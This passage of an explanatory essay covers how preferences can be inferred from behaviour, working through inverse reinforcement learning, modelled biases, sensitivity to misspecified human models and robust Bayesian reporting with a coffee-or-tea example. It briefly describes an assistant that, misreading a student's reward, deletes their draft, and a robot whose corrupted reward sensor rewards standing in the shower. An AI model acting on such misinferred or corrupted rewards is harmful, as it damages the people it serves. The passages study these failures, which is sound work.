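*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work with two experts who share a reward and an environment but discount the future differently. It also covers two or three experts in different environments. The shared reward is the demanding assumption. If a patient woman drinks coffee on 80% of mornings and her impatient brother on 54%, they may both have the reward $r_h$, or they may like different drinks. The observer must also know both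 discount factors.

A person working to a deadline plans over a shorter horizon as the deadline approaches, so one person's choices can reveal several horizons. On the last step of a task with a known end, the choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of the ending. On the step before, it also reflects one step of the future, and so on. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward is the same function at every step, it can be identified up to a constant, provided the agent can reach every state and its actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states. The observer must know the value of the ending and needs records of many separate episodes, because a single long record contains only one ending.

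### Errors that travel with the person

All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward. The table adds a person who has the reward $-r$ and consistently acts against it, as T does.

| Situation | $r$, pursues it | $r_h$, pursues it | $-r$, acts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill, discount factor 0.9 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pill | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| No pill, discount factor 0.5 | 80% | 54% | 80% |
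| Last morning before a known end | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The pill, the change in patience and the deadline all separate $r$ from $r_h$, but none of them separates $r$ from $-r$, because negating both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh's experiments would return the reverse of this person's preferences, and no inconsistency would reveal the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat ambiguity from an unknown planner as a third kind, beyond the two that Amin and Singh describe.

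A new environment does help if the error depends on some feature of the old one. Suppose the person wants tea but, half asleep, usually reaches for the jar on the left, which holds coffee. If somebody swaps the jars, this person will drink tea on 80% of mornings, while C still predicts coffee. But the observer has to assume that the error is a habit of reaching left. If the person instead reaches for the coffee by mistake wherever it is, swapping the jars changes nothing.

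### Sparse rewards

An observer can choose among the rewards that fit instead of collecting more evidence. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They consider softmax choosers whose reward may change over time, which makes the set of compatible rewards even larger.

One way to choose among the remaining rewards is to pick one that changes as few times as possible. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending each period for as long as an unchanging reward can explain it. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. If several rewards tie for the minimum, the algorithm picks one of them. The other way is to look for a reward built from as few features as possible. That problem is harder, and they solve an approximate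 version.

These assumptions are reasonable when the observer knows something about the task. If a person's taste in drinks rarely changes, a reward that switches every morning is a poor explanation. But $-r$ changes as often as $r$ and needs the same number of features, so neither criterion can separate C from T. Both criteria apply only to the reward and hold the planner fixed.

### Named biases

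Another approach is to assume that the planner may have particular biases and infer them together with the reward. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to do this in 2015 for biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but may take the \$100 when the thirtieth day arrives. No one with a constant discount factor would reverse the choice, so within this family of planners the reversal is evidence of the bias.

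Some behaviour gives evidence about both the bias and the reward. For example, someone walking towards a large reward might take a long and risky detour around a small one. A person who didn't care for the small reward would have no reason to avoid it, and a rational person who liked it could collect it or walk past. The detour makes sense for someone who likes the small reward and expects to give in to it if they pass it.

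A known bias can even make a person's objectives easier to infer than a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about how they value them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which reveals their preference.

Specifying the agent's bias does not remove all ambiguity about its reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the remaining ambiguity as a set of reward transformations that leave the policy unchanged, as reward shaping does for an agent that chooses by softmax.

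The list of possible biases also has to include the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

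### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer how a person plans without being given a list of biases. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks (Assumption 1). This isn't enough, because someone who always maximises $r$ and someone who always minimises $-r$ both plan consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal (2a) or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks (2b).

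The tasks were 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who misjudge risks, and gave the learner 8,000 demonstrations. Under 2b, they also supplied the rewards for 7,000 of these, and the learner had to infer the other 1,000. A neural network served as the planner. The score is the true reward an optimal planner collects when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

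| What the learner assumes about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Takes better actions with higher probability | 79.7% |
| Plans consistently, with some rewards known (1 and 2b) | 89.5% |
| Plans consistently and close to optimally (1 and 2a) | 86.4% |
| Plans consistently (1 only) | 2.6% |

To apply 2a, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted planner and reward together to fit the demonstrations. The learner in the last row skipped the first step. It recovered almost none of the reward but predicted actions better. With optimal demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new gridworlds where only the walls had moved, compared with 63.6% for the learner that had first imitated an optimal planner. An observer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the learner with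 the less accurate reward.

Learning the planner lowered performance when the demonstrators were optimal, because the network plans only approximately. An exact model of an optimal planner scored 98.1%, while the learner with known rewards scored 86.9%. But the exact model scored only 8.7% when the demonstrators added softmax noise to otherwise optimal plans. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. All their demonstrators were simulated, which let them check the inferred rewards.

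Assumption 2b could separate C from T. Suppose we assume that the coffee drinker prefers \$10 to \$5 about as strongly as they prefer one drink to the other. C's planner would then choose the \$10 80% of the time, and T's planner would choose it 20% of the time. If the person takes the \$10 eight times out of ten, the odds of C against T rise by a factor of $4^8/4^2 = 4{,}096$.

This evidence depends on assuming that the person wants more money and that they make choices about money and breakfast in the same way. Shah and colleagues call the second kind of assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who makes sensible choices about money might choose breakfast against their own preferences.

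### Raising and measuring attention

Xing models the log odds of choosing one answer over another as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a default, $\beta$ is attention and $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Xing mainly recommends increasing attention on the comparisons that matter, rather than simply collecting more votes.

A larger $\beta$ can greatly reduce the number of votes needed. Suppose the difference in reward is either 1 or −1, there is no default, and we want to get the sign right at least 95% of the time in both cases. Xing's lower bound on the number of votes is 4 when $\beta$ is 1 and 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is zero, no number of votes is enough.

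A change in attention can also separate a preference from a default. If a rater judges the same pair twice, with attention $\beta_1$ and then $\beta_2$, subtracting the log odds gives

$$\ell_2 - \ell_1 = (\beta_2 - \beta_1)\Delta$$

The default cancels, so if we know that attention went up, the direction of the change gives the sign of $\Delta$ but not its size. For example, we could ask the coffee drinker to think for a minute before choosing. If the rate of coffee rises from 80% to 90%, they want coffee. If it falls to 60%, they want tea and had mostly been choosing coffee out of habit. If it stays at 80%, either they are indifferent, as in H (acts from habit), or the minute did not change their attention.

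The calculation assumes that thinking changes neither the habit nor the preference, and that it makes choices follow the preference more closely. If thinking strengthened T's error instead, moving $\beta$ from −1 to −1.6, the rate at which someone who wants tea chooses coffee would rise to 90%.

Xing also recommends recording how long people take. In the experiment with tilted bars, which included 31,854 choices, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. An extra second spent looking at one bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, roughly the effect of one full step of real difference.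 However, people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Response times could therefore help show whether an even split between two answers means the answers are equally good or raters missed something. Xing cautions that the task tested perception rather than preference, and that response times depend on how hard a choice is. For the coffee drinker, a quick decision would be some evidence of a strong preference, though a strong habit may lead to an equally quick one. Response times would not help distinguish C from T, because their preferences are equally strong and differ only in direction.

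### Approval as a second source

People often approve of things they don't do. In a comment on Armstrong's post about learning preferences, Sammy Martin suggests using this difference as evidence of bias. If a person wants the same things when acting and when judging actions, but some of their biases differ, then any disagreement between their actions and judgments must come from bias. For instance, people seem to discount the future less in the preferences they state than in the choices they make.

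Speech is behaviour too, and Martin accepts that the observer still needs outside information about what counts as a bias, but expects the observer to need less of it with two sources than with one. How much less is an empirical question. The method also can't detect a bias that equally affects what people do and what they approve of. When the coffee drinker says "I ought to drink tea", the observer still has to decide whether the statement or the coffee drinking is closer to what the drinker wants.

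### Reading the mechanism

Two people can act alike for different reasons, and seeing how each reached the decision might tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the shared cards. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens, but he has been playing as though he does. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

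Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. The first program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both Alices call, but anyone who read the programs would say the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that this reading depends on the names of the variables. It works only if the quantity labelled as the chance of winning really is the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the quantities in a brain. We could also watch a human Alice play other hands, including some where she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make a huge number of normative assumptions when we interpret what other people do. In Alice's case, one such assumption is that somebody who calls when they expect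 to win is trying to win.

Steven Byrnes asked in another comment on Armstrong's post whether a complete model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a rule that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The post supports that answer with a pessimistic scenario in which the faculty people use to interpret each other, which might supply the rule, is mixed up with everything else in the brain. An algorithm could not locate this faculty without already understanding what it does.

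Complete access to a program may not be enough to identify its objective. Suppose a small program stores 0 for tea and −1.386 for coffee, and tends to choose the drink with the lower number. The same code fits two interpretations. If higher numbers are better, the objective favours tea and the program tends to choose wrongly, as in T. If lower numbers are better, the objective favours coffee and the program tends to choose correctly, as in C.

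The strongest reply is that the same number in a brain might guide learning, planning, effort and emotion. If the person works harder to get coffee, is disappointed when it runs out and returns to places that serve it, then "cost" fits the stored number better than "value". Evidence about mechanism can also count against the degenerate decompositions. A planner that follows a fixed policy regardless of the reward behaves exactly like the person, but it poorly describes a brain that imagines and compares outcomes. If C, H and T make different claims about what happens in the brain, they are no longer observationally equivalent, and brain data can change their odds.

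This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it relies on a bridge from mechanism to wants.

 

We have to assume that a preference is whatever plays a certain part in learning, planning and emotion. Many people would accept this assumption, which is much weaker than perfect rationality. It may still leave hard cases, because the brain reuses its parts. Armstrong's example is moral feeling about purity, which uses some of the same mechanisms as disgust. If a bias and a preference use the same circuit, we won't be able to tell which one we are looking at, even with a complete map of the circuit.

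### The cost of a wrong model of the person

Every remedy so far uses a model of how people act on what they want, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much such errors affect the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small an error we allow in the model, there is a possible person who stays within that error in every state and for every reward, and for whom the observed actions are the most probable ones, but the squared distance between their true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct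 this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, which excludes sudden jumps. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most a constant times the error in the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for the person's true reward. In experiments in gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and with human players, they also found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

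In the coffee example, if an observer sets $\beta$ to 1 and ignores habit, and the person has a habit of 0.1, the observer overestimates $\Delta$ by 0.1, which hardly matters. But T also satisfies the concavity condition, and its planner differs from the assumed one by 1.2 bits a morning. The theorem does not rule out that an error this large reverses the inferred preference.

The observer can't tell from breakfasts which case applies. The theorem measures error by comparing the person's behaviour with the model's prediction for the true reward, which the observer doesn't know. With the inferred reward, the model fits the record perfectly in both cases. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify the reward, because they treat identifiability as a separate question. Their result is therefore useful to someone who already has a nearly correct model, but it doesn't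 help anyone find one.

A wrong model of how raters choose can rank answers incorrectly even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because they pay more attention when comparing B with C. The standard Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't account for differences in attention, ranks B above A, and more votes only increase the confidence it assigns to that order.

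The coffee drinker's record can likewise lead to a confident wrong answer or an uncertain one, depending on what the observer assumes about habit. After 10,000 mornings with coffee on 80% of them, an observer who assumes there is no habit has a 95% interval for $\Delta$ from 1.34 to 1.44. An observer who allows for a habit between 0 and 2 still has the earlier range, from about −0.61 to 1.39. If H is true, $\Delta$ is zero, which lies within the second range. The first observer's estimate is then 55 standard errors from the truth, even though it fits the data perfectly.

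## Report and act on a result that still depends on the prior

Several objectives may still fit the behaviour after an observer has used all the available evidence and assumptions. The observer then has to report the result, and often has to act on it. In the report, the observer can separate what comes from the data from what comes from the prior, but has to combine the two to make a decision.

### Start with the identified set

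A report should begin with the identified set and the assumptions behind it, because observers who share those assumptions will come to agree on the set whatever their priors. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) points out that an interval estimate for the set doesn't require a prior for where the true value lies inside it.

In the version of the coffee example where $\beta$ is 1 and habit adds between 0 and 2 to the log odds, the identified set for $\Delta$ at a rate of 80% runs from −0.61 to 1.39. A reader who thinks habit adds at most 1 can work out that $\Delta$ would lie between 0.39 and 1.39, so the person would definitely want coffee.

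The next step is to vary the prior and see how the conclusions change. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* recommends varying only the conditional prior $p(\theta \mid \phi)$, which data cannot revise, and keeping a single prior for $\phi$. If the observer also varied the prior for $\phi$, the most extreme conclusions might come from priors that fit the record badly, and a reader could mistake this for a lack of evidence. With a single prior for $\phi$, every prior in the set gives the record the same probability, and the competing rules for updating a set of priors all lead to the same posteriors.

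### A range of posteriors

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, turn this advice into a method, which Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, explain in a review:

1. Choose one prior for $\phi$ and update it in the usual way.
2. Work out the identified set for each value of $\phi$.
3. Allow every conditional prior that puts all its probability inside the identified set.
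4. Report the range of each posterior quantity over all these priors.

The third step allows infinitely many priors, but the range of results can be computed without trying each one. Across these priors, the lowest possible probability of a statement is the posterior probability that it holds throughout the identified set, and the highest is the posterior probability that it holds somewhere in the set. Both can be estimated by drawing many values of $\phi$ from its posterior and counting how often each case occurs. The posterior mean can lie anywhere between the average lower and upper ends of the identified set.

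Suppose the record covers 100 mornings, 80 of them with coffee. The posterior for $\phi$, the log odds of coffee, is roughly normal with mean 1.386 and standard deviation 0.25. The identified set for $\Delta$ runs from $\phi - 2$ to $\phi$. The whole set is positive only if $\phi$ exceeds 2, which has a probability of about 0.7%, but some of it is almost certainly positive. The probability that this person prefers coffee could therefore be anything from 0.7% to nearly 100%. A uniform conditional prior gives 69%.

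Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a robust credible region, which has at least the stated probability under every posterior in the set. One such region is the shortest interval that contains the whole identified set with that probability.

| Summary of $\Delta$ | 100 mornings | 10,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Range of posterior means | −0.61 to 1.39 | −0.61 to 1.39 |
| 90% robust credible region | −1.02 to 1.80 | −0.65 to 1.43 |
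| 90% interval with a uniform conditional prior | −0.61 to 1.39 | −0.51 to 1.29 |

As the record grows, the robust region shrinks towards the identified set from outside, whereas the interval from the single prior ends up inside the set. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the range of posterior means converges on the true identified set and that the robust region covers this set at its stated rate in large samples. Both results assume that the set has no gaps. If it has gaps, the method estimates the smallest interval that spans the set.

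More data can widen the range of probabilities. Both earlier analysts gave W (weakly wants coffee) a prior probability of 45%, so the probability that the person wants coffee started at 45% or more under any conditional prior. After ten mornings with eight coffees, the lower limit is 25%. If the long-run rate is 80%, the lower limit eventually falls to zero, because the data rules out W, the only hypothesis that would have settled the question.

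The range can also be narrow. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), a paper on macroeconomic models, compares robust and standard intervals for how the oil market responds to a supply shock and finds them similar, so the conditional prior matters little there. It also mentions applications where robust methods showed that much of the apparent information came from the conditional prior. A reader who sees only the standard interval can't tell how much the conditional prior contributed.

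### Smaller sets of priors

The full range includes priors that nobody holds, such as one that assigns probability 1 to the coffee drinker wanting tea. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) object that the set of priors is huge and may contain unrealistic ones that put all their probability on an extreme scenario. Allowing every prior also discards evidence from other sources. For example, earlier studies may suggest a plausible range for how strongly labour supply responds to wages, even if they don't justify one exact prior.

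*Estimation Under Ambiguity* therefore starts from a benchmark conditional prior and allows any other within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. Take Analyst 1's limiting posterior as the benchmark, with 73% on C (wants coffee), 18% on H (indifferent, acts from habit) and 9% on T (wants tea and errs). Serving coffee instead of tea gains 1.386 under C, nothing under H and −1.386 under T. The expected gain under the benchmark is

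$$0.727 \times 1.386 - 0.091 \times 1.386 = 0.88$$

The prior least favourable to coffee is found by multiplying the benchmark probability of each hypothesis by $e^{-\text{gain}/\kappa}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1, with $\kappa$ chosen so that the prior lies on the edge of the allowed set. At a distance of 0.1 bits, this prior is 57% for C, 24% for H and 19% for T.

| Priors allowed | Expected gain from coffee over tea |
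|---|---|
| Analyst 1's only | 0.88 |
| Within 0.1 bits of Analyst 1's | 0.52 to 1.18 |
| Within 0.52 bits of Analyst 1's | 0 to 1.386 |
| All priors on C, H and T | −1.386 to 1.386 |

A reader's prior would have to be at least 0.52 bits away from Analyst 1's before tea became as good a choice as coffee. Few people have an intuition for such distances, so *Estimation Under Ambiguity* suggests checking what range of prior means a distance implies for some familiar quantity, and choosing a distance whose range matches existing knowledge.

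Another common set of priors is easier to interpret. The observer keeps weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the benchmark prior and distributes the remaining $\varepsilon$ in any way. For Analyst 1, coffee remains the better choice however the remainder is distributed, until $\varepsilon$ reaches almost 39%.

Some sets of priors cause problems when an observer looks for the worst case after seeing the data. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example that we can read as an official deciding whether to approve a policy. The policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the official's own population is within 1 of that. The official also believes that the effect in their own population is zero on average, so approval has an expected value of zero under every allowed prior.

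Suppose the study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the official considers the worst case after each possible result. After a bad result, the worst case comes from a prior on which the average effect at home is −3 or 3, depending on the study population. After a good result, it comes from a prior on which the effect is −1 or 1. Averaged over the two results, approval now looks 0.8 worse than rejection, although no single allowed prior gives that figure.

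Lim proves that this kind of inconsistency disappears exactly when the set of priors lets beliefs vary separately within each identified set. Allowing every conditional prior meets this condition, but the official's belief about the overall average does not, because it links the beliefs allowed at −2 to those allowed at 2.

### Coffee or tea

Analyst 2, whose probabilities for C and T are the reverse of Analyst 1's, expects a loss of 0.88 from serving coffee instead of tea. Coffee is the better choice whenever C is more probable than T, and whoever writes the report can state this condition without endorsing any prior.

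Someone who trusts neither analyst could look at regret, which is how far an action falls short of the best one. The table gives the average regret per morning.

| Action | If C is true | If H is true | If T is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve coffee | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Always serve tea | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Serve each half the time | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
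| Let the person choose | 0.277 | 0 | 1.109 | 1.109 |

The last row assumes that each drink has the same value every morning, so someone who wants coffee makes a mistake by choosing tea. Letting the person choose then amounts to serving coffee 80% of the time and is not a neutral option.

In every row, the regrets under C and T add up to 1.386, so the larger one is at least 0.693. Serving each drink half the time achieves that minimum.

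*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Without further assumptions, the robot can't tell whether standing in the shower is really that good or the sensor is wrong.

The proof pairs each hypothesis with its reverse, as C pairs with T. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any account of the true rewards and of how the sensor distorts them, there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the sensor distorts it in the opposite way. Both accounts predict the same readings, so the robot behaves identically under both. Whatever reward it earns under one account, it misses under the other, so its regrets under the two accounts add up to the gap between the best and worst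 policies. For the pair where this gap is largest, at least one regret must be half the gap or more, so every policy can incur at least half the maximal regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to inferred human rewards. If every reward function fits a person's behaviour, then whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function would give it at least half the maximal regret.

The bound covers the worst case but doesn't measure how likely that case is. It also assumes the assistant knows nothing about the value of any outcome, and a little knowledge can improve the guarantee. Suppose a present unrelated to drinks, such as a book, is worth 1 more than the wrong drink under both C and T, and at least as much as either drink under H. Giving the book then has a regret of at most 0.386, which is better than alternating between coffee and tea.

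By Analyst 1's probabilities, the cautious choice of alternating has an expected regret of 0.57 a morning, compared with 0.13 for serving coffee. By the same figures, finding out the truth is worth at most 0.13 a morning to either analyst, even though they disagree about the answer, and up to 0.69 to someone guarding against the worst case. A confident prior therefore weakens the incentive to run a test that might correct it.

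### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the same action is best under every hypothesis in the identified set, the observer can act without choosing among them. For example, if other evidence rules out T, only C and H remain, and serving coffee has no regret under either.

The same can happen when the identified set is an interval. If habit adds between 0 and 2 to the log odds, a person who drinks coffee on 95% of mornings has a $\Delta$ between 0.94 and 2.94. We don't know how strongly this person wants coffee, but coffee is the right drink to serve. With this limit on habit, coffee is the right choice for anyone who drinks it on more than 88% of mornings.

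An observer can check this by finding the best action under each remaining hypothesis, or at the two ends of the interval. The observer has to do this for the situation in which somebody will act, because a change such as the headache pill can reverse which action is best.

### Predictions in a new environment

A forecaster can also report a range for what someone will do after a change. In the headache example, the record without the pill is compatible with any rate of coffee drinking with it. If the forecaster can assume that the long-run value of waking with a clear head exceeds that of waking with a headache by between 0 and 3.08, the rate with the pill must be between 20% and 80%.

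In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive ranges of this kind for AI agents. They assume that the agent maximises a quantity the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. Even knowing what the agent wants, the observer can't always predict what it will do elsewhere, because the observer doesn't know the agent's model of how these effects come about.

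In one of their examples, an AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure affects the outcome. A second drug then fixes everyone's blood pressure at the same level. One causal model that fits all the earlier data implies that A will now succeed for 20% of patients and B for 80%. Another that also fits the data implies 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI that uses the first model will choose B, and one that uses the second will choose A.

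Over all models that fit, B's expected advantage over A ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data it could be from −1 to 1, so the AI's behaviour has narrowed the range but ruled out neither treatment. To rule out a treatment, the observer must show that some alternative is better in every model that fits. This tends to be easier if the new situation was common in the earlier data, and watching the AI in more environments also helps. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of the AI's behaviour can rule out either treatment if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how.

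The analysis also covers an AI that pursues a substitute for the measured outcome. If we know that the AI's own criterion counts at least 90% of the measured successes as successes, B's advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how the criterion relates to the measured outcome, the advantage could again be anything from −1 to 1.

Even an observer who knows the agent's objective cannot draw some conclusions about its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues define an AI as intending to be fair if, in its own model, changing someone's group would leave its expected utility the same. They prove that an observer can never establish from behaviour that an AI lacks this intention, but can establish a limit on how much harm the AI could expect its decisions to cause.

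### Whether one prior is enough

Lindley remarked that unidentifiability causes a Bayesian no real difficulty. In the same spirit, people who defend a single prior can point out that a prior is information. If Analyst 1 knows from other studies that few people act against their own tastes, ignoring this would be wasteful. An expected-utility decision needs only a posterior and a measure of loss. Giacomini and colleagues note another advantage, admissibility, which means that no other decision rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. A rule that minimises the worst expected loss after seeing the data doesn't always have this property.

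Presenting the result as a finding from the data misleads readers. If Analyst 1 reports a 73% probability that the person wants coffee, "based on 10,000 breakfasts", readers will think the figure came from the breakfasts and not from the prior. Giacomini and colleagues recommend publishing the robust results alongside the standard posterior, which lets readers see what the prior contributed.

Gustafson studied whether the shape of the posterior inside the identified set is useful. He measured the probability density that the posterior puts on the true value, averaging the log density over true values drawn from the analyst's prior. He compared this with the density from a uniform distribution over the identified set and from the prior cut off at the ends of the set. His examples were a clinical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment and a study of how a gene and an exposure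 jointly affect disease. In both, the posterior's density at the true value was typically 10–15% higher than that of the simpler distributions.

The posterior is bound to do best in this comparison, because the true values are drawn from the prior it is based on. Gustafson therefore also drew the true values in the clinical trial from a different distribution, changing how common it was for patients to follow their assignment, always take the treatment or never take it. The posterior still did better than the even spread.

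This check is weaker than it looks because Gustafson varied only the prior on how many patients are of each type, which can be learned from the trial data. He kept the analyst's assumed distribution for the outcomes nobody observes. The posterior therefore still had the right shape for every possible data set, so its advantage could not have disappeared.

The coffee example shows what happens when the part of the prior that data cannot revise is wrong. Suppose that among people who drink coffee on 80% of mornings, C, H and T occur in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. Analyst 1 then gives the true hypothesis an average probability (geometric mean) of 47%, while someone who splits the probability equally gives it 33%. If the real ratio is 1 to 2 to 8, Analyst 1's average drops to 12%.

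Whether to act on a single prior therefore depends on how good the evidence for it is, and the breakfasts can't provide that evidence. An analyst who uses the ratio 8 to 2 to 1 should say where it came from. If it came from a study of how often people's habits go against their tastes, readers can examine the study and ask whether it applies to this person. If it came from description lengths, readers should ask whether another reasonable language would reverse it.
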